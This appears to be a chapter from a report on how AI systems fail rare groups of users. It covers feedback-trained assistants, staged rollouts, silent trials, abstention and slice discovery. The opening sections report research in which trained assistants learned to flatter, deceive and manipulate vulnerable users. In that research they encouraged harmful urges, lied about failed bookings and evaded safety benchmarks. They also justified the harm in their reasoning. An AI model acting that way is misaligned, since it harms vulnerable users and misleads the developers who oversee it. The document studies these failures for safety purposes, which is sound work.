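*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when some users approve of harmful answers. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The assistant replied, and a language model playing the user rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the assistant on these labels. They repeated the cycle with the updated assistant and new users until ratings stopped rising. This process resembles Cursor's loop, except that the users were simulated people rather than real programmers.

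| Setting | Situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants approval for an urge such as drinking, gambling or violence | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | To say the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To play down the harm, so that more users went ahead |
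| Politics | The user's question reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

At first, all the simulated users were what Williams and colleagues call "gameable", meaning that a model could win their positive feedback by harmful means. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered taking medicine from work to sell. The trained assistant called the plan clever and offered advice on not getting caught.

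Realistically, not all users would reward such advice, so the researchers then mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority, described in the assistant's notes as gullible or too dependent on it, gave high ratings to encouragement of their harmful urges. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage those urges while treating nearly everyone else well.

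The earlier finding that training neglects small groups applies when improving a small group's results would make the majority's worse. Here the assistant could tell the groups apart, so it could give each one whatever that group rewarded. Suppose a harmful answer gains three rating points with a gameable user and loses three with anyone else. An assistant that can't tell users apart gains from harmful answers only if more than half of all users are gameable, while one that can tell them apart gains whenever the current user is probably gameable, however rare such users are.

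Ratings can also give a small group of users outsized influence. If the warmest reactions come from the 2% of users whose ratings are easy to game, and a developer treats the warmest 6.25% of all reactions as positive examples, those users supply nearly a third of the examples.

The notes more or less told the assistant whom to target, so Williams and colleagues also ran versions with fainter clues. In one, gameable users differed from the others only in their favorite color, and the assistant learned the harmful behavior even faster. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the assistant had to tell the users apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the rest. However, half the users were gameable in these follow-up tests, so they don't show that such faint clues would be enough when only 2% of users are gameable.

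### Why the remedies and safety tests fell short

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm.

They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried versions of the filter with a simple instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm score, and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most obvious harm, but the assistant still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to nudge people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

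Standard tests gave little warning of the harmful behavior. Scores on two tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one of toxic language often did not change after training, even when every user had been gameable. With 2% gameable users, the scores matched the original model's. The safety examples improved the test scores without fixing the therapy behavior, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy worked. When the researchers had the assistant write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful answers as good for the user.

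The experiment used simulated users, and they rewarded harm because the researchers had instructed them to. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting users who took the harmful action had a good experience afterward, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The main model was small by today's standards, though similar behavior emerged in models of up to 27 billion parameters. The results show that training on approval can produce targeted harm, but not how often this happens in real products.

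Later work suggests that feedback can mislead a model even when no user is especially vulnerable. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) used a separate model to judge from simulated users' reactions which of small models' attempts had succeeded. Each night, the small models were trained on that day's attempts that had been judged successful. In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see whether the assistant had completed their request. The judging model read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

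In a shopping test, the users did know the outcome, but some were polite about failure. Three of five runs with one version of the judge collapsed after the first night because the assistant had learned from one to three warm thank-yous from people who were giving up. These models are even smaller than Llama-3-8B, and a large developer would be unlikely to retrain on three examples. But if people in some group tend to be more polite about failure, more of their feedback will wrongly signal success.

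### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, too much on users' approval. The update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the assistant's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favor agreeable answers. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

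The checks before release mostly looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers who talked to it said that it "felt" slightly off, but none of the formal release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favorable test results over these testers' concerns and released the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

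By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. The company has since promised to let concerns about behavior block a release, even when the A/B tests look good.

This is good evidence that approval ratings can mislead a large developer, though it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. It is weaker evidence for the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, because the update's flattery was widespread, which is probably also why OpenAI caught it within days. If the model had behaved this way with only 2% of users, the testers might never have felt that anything was off.

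### How many people is 0.15%?

Some of the users with the most to lose from an agreeable assistant make up much less than 2% of all users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of users show signs of a mental health crisis or unusual attachment in a given week. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). By August 2026 it had more than a billion users, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026). The last column below assumes a billion weekly users and unchanged shares.

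| Signs in a given week | Share of users | People, October 2025 | People, at a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some users more than once. The estimates are also uncertain because, when a condition is rare, even a low false-positive rate can inflate them substantially. If the true share is 0.15%, a detector that catches 90% of those users but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would report about 0.235%, more than 50% above the true share. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress or answered them badly.

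An A/B test is a poor safeguard here. A test on 100,000 users would include about 70 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the new version encouraged their delusions and they liked it, their ratings would count slightly in favor of releasing it. A larger test would include more of these users, but their ratings would still favor release. Williams and colleagues didn't report a test with a share of vulnerable users as low as 0.07%, though they saw little sign that the targeting faded as the share fell.

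Developers can improve a model's answers in such rare contexts if they look for them. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. OpenAI estimates that the resulting update to GPT-5 cut the rate of undesirable answers in these conversations by 65% to 80%. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so their ratings are a somewhat uncertain standard.

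OpenAI's new model gave acceptable answers 91% of the time, up from 77%, on the company's automated test of conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%. ABC7 Bay Area, however, took the result to mean that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time.

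### Smaller languages

OpenAI's post gives these results for all languages together, which could hide a serious problem in a small one. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the fastest growth in their share of ChatGPT's users since July 2023. If the global shares apply, a language with a million weekly users has about 1,500 people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning, or 0.1% of the worldwide total if ChatGPT has a billion weekly users. If the assistant went from answering all 1,500 well to answering them all badly, its worldwide failure rate for such users would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point.

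There is some reason to worry about these users. In the multilingual exam results described earlier, the leading commercial models did well in most languages but much worse on facts recorded mainly in local sources. An assistant needs that kind of local knowledge to direct someone to a crisis line in a small country. It could write fluent, sympathetic Kazakh and still give a number that doesn't work. This is an inference from exam questions, though, and running the clinicians' tests in each language would check it.

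### Can personalisation help unusual users?

Learning from conversations can also help unusual users if the model adapts to each person, as the single-user assistants described earlier do. Jin and colleagues studied the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users. About 85% preferred a serious, formal tone and 5% a casual one. 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% answers that a beginner could follow. A single model trained on everyone's feedback would tend to be formal and expert, which would not suit many users.

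To solve this, they have a language model summarise each user's past conversations in a short description, and train the assistant to take the description into account. Both versions of the method beat strong alternatives at personalisation and at following instructions, and a study with human judges gave similar results. But the method needs a history of conversations, so it can do little for someone who tries the assistant twice and gives up.

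Kleine Buening and colleagues use one user's follow-up messages to adjust a model's weights. With a simulated user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, the adapted model's answers beat the original's more than 85% of the time after only 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. If 50 interactions are enough to adapt a model to each person, it would hardly matter how rare that person's tastes are.

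But tastes are an easy case, because the user is the best judge of them. A person in a manic episode may also consistently reward an assistant for agreeing that they should spend their savings. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from harmful feedback, and that personalisation without further safeguards could steer a model toward unsafe behavior. The targeting that Williams and colleagues found, where the assistant encouraged the gullible 2% of users, was in a sense also personalisation, and they expect it to get worse if each user has their own version of the model.

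Real users may also give fewer clear lessons than simulated ones do. Kongsilp's most cautious judge ignored any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict on the result. For two weeks this worked well in four of five runs, which reached scores of 53 to 60 on the shopping test. A model that learned from the true outcomes scored about 63. By day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, while that model was still at about 62. The lessons were still mostly correct, but there were too few to maintain the skill.

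## Does a staged rollout protect people in rare contexts?

OpenAI's small test of the flattering GPT-4o update was one step in a staged rollout, in which a developer releases a system to larger or harder groups, checking the results from each group before moving to the next. The aim is to find faults while few people are exposed to them. This works well for common faults, but the early groups may not include anyone affected by a rare fault.

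Developers stage releases in several ways, and often combine them.

| Form | How it works | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The system runs on live cases, but nobody acts on its output | Errors on real data, at little risk | How people respond to the output |
| Small random share | A random 1% of users, say, get the new version | Common faults in real use | Faults in contexts too rare to appear in the sample |
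| Volunteers | People sign up to go first | Problems that keen users notice | Faults that affect people who don't sign up |
| Easy places first | The developer starts with simple cases | Basic faults, at low risk | Faults specific to harder cases |
| Loosening review | People check every output at first, and later only a sample | Errors that a reviewer can recognise | Rare errors, once sampling begins |

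### Silent trials

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys will need surgery. On images held back from its training data, it had an AUROC of 0.90. Researchers at a Toronto children's hospital then ran it on new patients for several months without showing doctors its predictions. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, because it flagged every kidney.

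The new patients were younger, and the mix of left and right kidneys was different, but adjusting for these differences barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. A fault this large would have affected every patient, and the researchers found it before any doctor had relied on the model.

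The second trial was less informative about small groups. The model caught over 90% of the obstructed kidneys in every group the researchers could measure, but they had no figure for one postal area, presumably because none of the infants from there had an obstructed kidney. Researchers can at least count such gaps during a silent trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which sets out a six-stage path for medical AI, recommends recording how often a model encounters patients it was not built for.

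Silent trials also have limits. Somebody has to find out later which outputs were wrong, and a silent system may produce a useful warning that no doctor sees, which makes informed consent harder, according to *Transforming sepsis management*. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* adds that there is no standard way to run a silent trial. Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project to write guidelines, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

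### The rule of three and Utah's acne pilot

Suppose a stage ends without a single failure. By the rule of three, after *n* cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher rate, there would have been more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

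In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes topical acne treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, the AI prescribes directly to up to 500 patients and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

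If nothing serious goes wrong, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of serious problems at 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients, which would make the second limit 0.5%. These limits are slightly optimistic. Physicians can stop a bad prescription in the first stage, so a clean record from that stage reflects their work as well as the AI's. If the AI prescribes directly to only 400 of the first 500 patients, the limit for the AI alone is 0.75%.

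The rule holds only if the cases are independent, the system stays the same, later patients resemble earlier ones and somebody notices every failure. Even then, it limits only the average failure rate. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a skin condition that the AI mistakes for acne. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients has it. If one has it and does well, the failure rate for such patients could still be as high as 95%. The agreement target offers little protection, because the AI could misdiagnose every such patient and still agree with physicians more than 99% of the time.

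Nolla's earlier tests may provide more evidence about these patients than the pilot will. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, told KSL that the company had tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases. If those cases resembled the pilot's patients, about ten would involve the condition. Ten correct answers would lower the limit for this group to 26%, which is still high. That may be an acceptable risk for a mild skin treatment with a physician available by message, but it would not be for a car.

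### What a 1% release can catch

A popular online product collects cases much faster than the acne pilot, but it can also miss a rare context. Take the earlier example of a context that makes up 1 in 100,000 of a system's 10 million weekly interactions and has a 20% failure rate. A release to a random 1% of users covers 100,000 interactions a week and encounters the context about once. It produces 0.2 failures a week on average, so the chance of at least one failure in the first week is

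1 − *e*^(−0.2) ≈ 18%.

The developer has to wait 15 weeks, until the expected number of failures reaches three, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it moves to full release after two weeks, there is a 67% chance that it has seen no failures in this context. Full release then produces about 20 failures a week.

The 15-week estimate also assumes that the developer learns of every failure. If people report only 1% of failures, as in the earlier example, the wait is 1,500 weeks. It can be even longer if the developer picks a fixed group of users. If the same hundred people are in the context every week, there is a 37% chance that a random 1% of users includes none of them, in which case the developer will learn nothing about the context however long the stage lasts.

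A small release limits the damage while a developer responds. If a fix takes two weeks, a fully released system produces another 40 failures in that time, while a 1% release produces 0.4 on average. People in the rare context are therefore fairly safe during the 1% stage, but it will probably end before anyone discovers their problem. A silent trial on all 10 million interactions would produce the 20 failures a week without harming anyone, but it would help only if somebody could recognise them as failures.

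### Why a clean early stage can mislead

Developers often choose early users because they are easy to serve, whereas these calculations treat them as a random sample. Fadul told KSL that acne was "a good place to start" because topical treatments work well for it. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot excludes severe acne and anyone under 18. An older Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, excludes controlled substances, pain medication, stimulants for attention-deficit disorders and injectable drugs, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*.

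Starting with easy cases is sensible, and the patients left out are no worse off than before. But the evidence from easy cases doesn't necessarily apply to those patients. Fadul hopes to eventually offer the acne service to patients from the age of 13. If 13-year-olds differ from adults in ways that matter, the count of clean cases has to start again from zero for that age group.

Even when the early users include a rare group, developers usually decide whether to continue by looking at averages. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, simulated an experiment with 2,000 participants, half of whom received a treatment that had no effect on 90% of people and seriously harmed the other 10%. A standard test for harm, applied to everyone halfway through, stopped the experiment less than 20% of the time.

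Averaging over everyone dilutes the harm, as it did for the hospital model whose accuracy fell for 5% of patients. If the treatment makes outcomes one standard deviation worse for the 10%, the average harm after 1,000 participants is about 1.6 standard errors, below the 2.37 the test requires. In the harmed group alone, the average harm is five standard errors.

Investigators often don't know which group to check for harm. Adam and colleagues' method, CLASH, uses participants' characteristics to estimate how likely a treatment is to harm each one, and gives more weight to the people the treatment probably harms. They tried it on data from a technology company's test of a software update, which had made the product much worse in one region. CLASH would have stopped the test after 40,000 participants, compared with 60,000 for the standard method. But it works poorly when the data includes only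 10 or 20 people from the harmed group. The full test had 500,000 participants, so it would have included about five people from a context shared by only 1 in 100,000 people.

Some harms may also appear only after the early stages have ended. The first two stages of the acne pilot must last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so a harm that takes six months to develop might not appear until physicians had stopped reviewing every case. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. One concern was that patients who get refills without a proper assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment "for months or years".

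The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state declined because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase but not for the last, when physicians will check only a random sample. Growth also exposes more people to harms that are slow to appear. If the number of patients doubles every month and a harm takes six months to appear, the system will have 64 times as many patients when the first cases appear as it had when those patients started.

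### What happened with natalizumab

Drug approval is also a staged rollout. Companies usually test a new drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred and then a few thousand. If 3,000 people take it and none of them has a particular side effect, the true rate of that side effect could still be 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. So rare side effects often emerge only after licensing.

Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, is a well-documented example. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in November 2004 on the basis of one year of results from two-year trials. Three months later its makers took it off the market because people who had taken it in trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare and often fatal brain infection. Doctors then re-examined about 3,100 trial participants and confirmed three cases, or about 1 in 1,000. One of the three had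 died before the approval, but his doctors had wrongly attributed his death to a brain tumor.

The drug returned in 2006 under a program that registers and monitors every American patient. By early 2012, about 100,000 people worldwide had taken it and 212 had developed the infection, an average of about 2 in 1,000. That was enough cases for researchers to see how much the risk varied between patients. It was below 1 in 10,000 for people without antibodies to the virus that causes the infection. It was about 1 in 90 for people who had the antibodies, had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs and were in their third or fourth year of treatment. A one-year trial of any size could not have measured the risk in those later years.

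Developers can withdraw software much faster than a company can recall a drug. But natalizumab stayed the same drug, so evidence about it accumulated for years. An AI system may change every few weeks, and each update makes evidence from earlier versions less reliable.

### Designing the stages around rare contexts

One improvement is to set a separate requirement for each slice, a subset of cases that share some feature. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before Doctronic's AI can renew drugs in that class on its own. If all 250 go well, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2% for every class, however rarely doctors prescribe it. If the requirement were instead 250 reviews across all drugs, a class that made up 1% of renewals would probably get only two or three.

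This makes the rollout slower for people who take uncommon drugs, but in the meantime a physician checks their renewals. The bigger weakness is that the rollout is divided by type of drug rather than by type of patient. Someone with an unusual combination of illnesses may take a very common drug, in a class that has already passed. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state planned to collect data on particular patient populations later.

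Developers can also seek out people in rare contexts and include them early, under supervision. If the system fails in 20% of these cases, 14 supervised cases give a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure. In the earlier example, a random sample would need about 1.4 million interactions to include 14 cases of the rare context. A few people who move their wheelchairs backward with their feet could test a car on a closed course in an afternoon, at very little risk, though the tests would have to resemble real crossings. Seeking people out works only for contexts the developer has thought of.

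A developer can decide in advance what will trigger a withdrawal. Waymo left the freeways after a series of incidents and a state ban. In Utah, officials can change or cancel a pilot if it misses its safety targets. In both cases people have to decide, which can take weeks. An automatic rule could return a category of cases to human review as soon as its failures exceeded a set number.

In the earlier example, full release produces about three failures a day in the rare context. If the system handed work in that context back to people within a day of the first failure, there would be about four failures, compared with about 40 if the decision took two weeks. The number of failures that triggers this handover would have to vary by context, because a rule that reacted to every failure would shut down the common contexts immediately. Someone or something would also have to recognise which context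 a failure belonged to. There is little evidence on how well such rules work in hospitals, since *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found few direct studies of how organisations monitor, change and retire their models.

### Handing difficult cases to a human

All of these designs need somewhere to send cases the system isn't ready for. Utah's pilots use rules that people wrote in advance, which protect patients in the rare contexts those people listed. Doctronic's AI must pass a case to a physician if it is complex, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information. In another renewal pilot described by the Utah Department of Commerce, pregnancy, suicidality, signs of mania or severe side effects trigger an immediate review.

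A more general approach is to have the model abstain when it has low confidence. This should help in contexts that nobody anticipated if the model is less confident in them, but often it isn't. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose every time, but for the groups with the lowest accuracy, it rose less than for others or even fell.

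The best of the five results for the worst-off group came from a test in which the model judged how the meanings of two sentences were related. When it answered only the half of the cases in which it was most confident, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a test on hair color in celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-off group fell as the model answered fewer cases.

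This happens because a model that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong. One of the X-ray tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube, and then confidently clear patients who have the fluid but no tube. Those patients may not have been diagnosed yet, so they most need the model to work.

For example, suppose each answer has a score equal to the model's confidence, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 1 for a common group and −0.25 for a rare one. The model abstains when its confidence is below 1.

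| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the model answers every case | 84% | 40% |
| Cases handed to a human | 48% | 67% |
| Accuracy on the cases it still answers | 96% | 32% |
| Wrong answers from the model, before and after | 16% → 2% | 60% → 23% |

When the model abstains on some cases, its remaining answers are less accurate for the rare group than before, but it gives that group far fewer wrong answers in total. Whether abstention helps the rare group therefore depends largely on how well people handle the 67% of cases the model doesn't answer. It also depends on whether anyone checks the answers the model still gives, because a doctor who sees only its confident answers may trust them more.

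Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy for every group when the model was already about equally accurate across groups. They achieved that similar accuracy with group DRO, which needs group labels during training, so developers can't use it for a context that nobody has identified.

Even when a model correctly flags the cases it is uncertain about, it may send some groups' cases to humans much more often than others'. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstaining can widen existing gaps. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports that several deferral methods send humans a disproportionate number of cases from whichever category was scarce in the training data. The categories in that study were types of answer, such as hate speech, not groups of people.

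The effect isn't universal. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models predicted whether students would answer a question correctly, and abstained on 20% of cases overall. Across four levels of student ability, the abstention rate ranged only from 16% to 23%, and errors were about one and a half times as common among the cases where the models abstained. But each level contained a quarter of the students, so this is weak evidence about rare groups.

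More frequent hand-overs to a human may not disadvantage an acne patient in Utah, who can reach a physician through the app at no extra cost. They are riskier when the human has less information than the machine or has to answer quickly. The Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin on January 12 had sent a query to a human first.

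## How can developers find the rare contexts in which a system will fail?

A developer can recruit testers from a rare context, or hold back release there, only if it knows that the context exists. Developers have to search for these contexts because there are too many possible situations to test them all, and failures may occur in only a tiny fraction of them. They can list possible contexts, read records of past use, sort known errors, or have software generate new tests. They can also ask people who already know where problems occur.

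### Listing contexts and combining them

Developers usually start with the operational design domain. They break it into factors, such as weather and road type, and list a few values for each. Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

Pairwise testing reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of values appear together in at least one test. Suppose a developer describes encounters with a stopped school bus by four factors with three values each. That makes 81 combinations, but nine tests cover every pair:

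| Test | Position of the bus | Light | Children | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ahead | Day | Boarding | None |
| 2 | Ahead | Dusk | Crossing | Stopped |
| 3 | Ahead | Night | Out of sight | Driving past |
| 4 | Oncoming | Day | Crossing | Driving past |
| 5 | Oncoming | Dusk | Out of sight | None |
| 6 | Oncoming | Night | Boarding | Stopped |
| 7 | Around a corner | Day | Out of sight | Stopped |
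| 8 | Around a corner | Dusk | Boarding | Driving past |
| 9 | Around a corner | Night | Crossing | None |

The more factors there are, the more tests this saves. Ten factors form 45 pairs. If each factor has four values, each pair has 16 combinations, for a total of 720. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (2021) gives this count as an upper limit on the tests needed. In practice, a few dozen are enough, because each test covers one combination from each of the 45 pairs.

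The method works because most software faults depend on only a few factors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of failures. Testing only pairs finds fewer. The nine tests above cover only 36 of the 108 possible three-way combinations. They also omit the combination that occurred in Austin on January 12, when a Waymo met an oncoming bus in daylight while students were boarding and other cars were driving past.

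Combinatorial testing also suits learned models less well than ordinary software. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers have to divide continuous factors, such as brightness, into a few values. It defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that appear in a dataset, so a developer can also use the method to look for gaps in its training data.

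A bigger weakness is that developers can combine only the factors they have listed. In Austin, a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer, which few people would include in a list of road conditions. A list of pedestrians might well include wheelchair users but omit a woman who pushes her wheelchair backward with her feet.

### Mining logs and reports

Records of real use contain situations that nobody thought to anticipate. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic searches conversations with its Claude assistant without having staff read them. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and groups nearby embeddings into clusters. A model then titles and describes each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts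 can browse.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Developers also need a measure of error for each cluster of topics, because the clusters alone don't show where a system fails. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety filters flagged the conversations in a cluster with how worrying another model judged them to be. The mismatches showed that the filters often flagged harmless requests about résumés and about combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

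This works much less well for small groups. To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with few conversations or few accounts, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. If a context makes up 1 in 100,000 interactions, as in the earlier example, a sample of a million conversations would include about ten from it, fewer than that minimum.

A full week of 10 million conversations would include about 100 of the rare ones and, at the same price, would cost under $5,000 to process. But if the software sorted the 10 million into 5,000 clusters, each would have 2,000 conversations on average, and the 100 would probably be grouped into a larger cluster of similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behavior.

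Clio leaves out some rare contexts deliberately, to protect privacy. It treats information that could identify a village of 100 people as private, so a rule that protects a small community can also hide a fault that affects only that community. Anthropic drops the minimum group size when it investigates misuse, and restricts the results to a few authorized staff. A developer could make a similar exception to look for harmful errors.

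Complaints are a more concentrated source of failures than ordinary conversations. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) splits 90,048 support chats into about 148,200 separate concerns, then clusters the concerns. Splitting helps when someone mentions an unusual problem in passing while complaining about a common one. A hospital or taxi fleet could presumably split and cluster its incident reports the same way.

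These methods miss people who aren't in the records, such as users who gave up early and pedestrians who never had a way to complain. A developer can compare its users with an outside count, such as a census of languages, and interview people who left. This shows who is missing, but not what went wrong for them.

### From a pile of errors to a named group

If a developer has test data with correct answers, it can look for what the errors have in common. Researchers call this slice discovery. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, set out an early method with three steps:

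1. Convert each image into an embedding, using a model that places images and text in the same space. A photograph of a wheelchair then lies near the word "wheelchair".
2. Sort the images into groups by their embeddings, their correct labels and the tested model's predictions. A setting controls the balance. If labels and predictions count for too little, the groups are just images that look alike, and if they count for too much, the groups contain the same kind of mistake but have nothing else in common.
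3. Average the embeddings in a group, subtract the average for the main category, and find the nearest phrase in a long list. For a group of missed pedestrians, subtracting the average pedestrian might leave something close to "wheelchair".

The researchers built 1,235 tests with known weak groups. Domino found the right group in 36% of them, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. On natural images, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first for about 35% of the rare groups. These groups each made up 1% to 10% of a category, which is common compared with cases in the long tail.

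Newer methods often name a possible weakness first and then test for it. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model propose conditions that might cause trouble, such as "bicycle at night", and adds others from descriptions of the actual images. A second model scores how well each object in the test data fits each condition. If errors become more common as the fit improves, the method keeps the condition as a likely weakness.

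On a set of real detection errors that experts had sorted into groups, 73% of the ten best-matching examples belonged to the right group, compared with 63% for the strongest competing method. The test was somewhat easier than real use because the researchers replaced all errors outside the chosen groups with correct answers.

Proposals from general knowledge alone scored 62%, and proposals from the images alone scored 21%. This is encouraging for rare contexts because a model can suggest a condition that hardly ever appears in the data. But checking the suggestion still takes examples, and the method could neither confirm nor reject "cars occluded severely by trees" because too few cars fitted the description. The method excludes any comparison with fewer than about five examples, and it would take about 100,000 cases to find five examples of a context that occurs once in 20,000.

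The name given to a group of errors can also be too broad. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model may do badly on the examples a method found but not on everything the name covers. If a method labels a group of errors "wheelchair users" when all of them involve wheelchair users moving backward, the developer may test the model on wheelchair users moving forward, get good results and conclude that there is no problem. Somebody needs to look at the original errors before ruling the problem out.

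Correctly naming a group that a system fails on can lead to a fix. Zhang and colleagues found that a detector often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. Retraining on all the bicycle images raised its precision score for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, while retraining with extra weight on the partly hidden ones raised it to 33.6. For the weighted retraining, they used group DRO, described earlier, and got the group labels it needs from slice discovery.

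### Generating tests that move toward failure

Slice discovery can find only failures that are already in the data. An adaptive search creates new cases and uses each result to choose the next one. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models. Starting from existing exam questions, a model writes new ones, either on topics the search has neglected or as small variations on a question the tested model struggled with. It uses web searches and code to work out the correct answers, and another model marks the replies.

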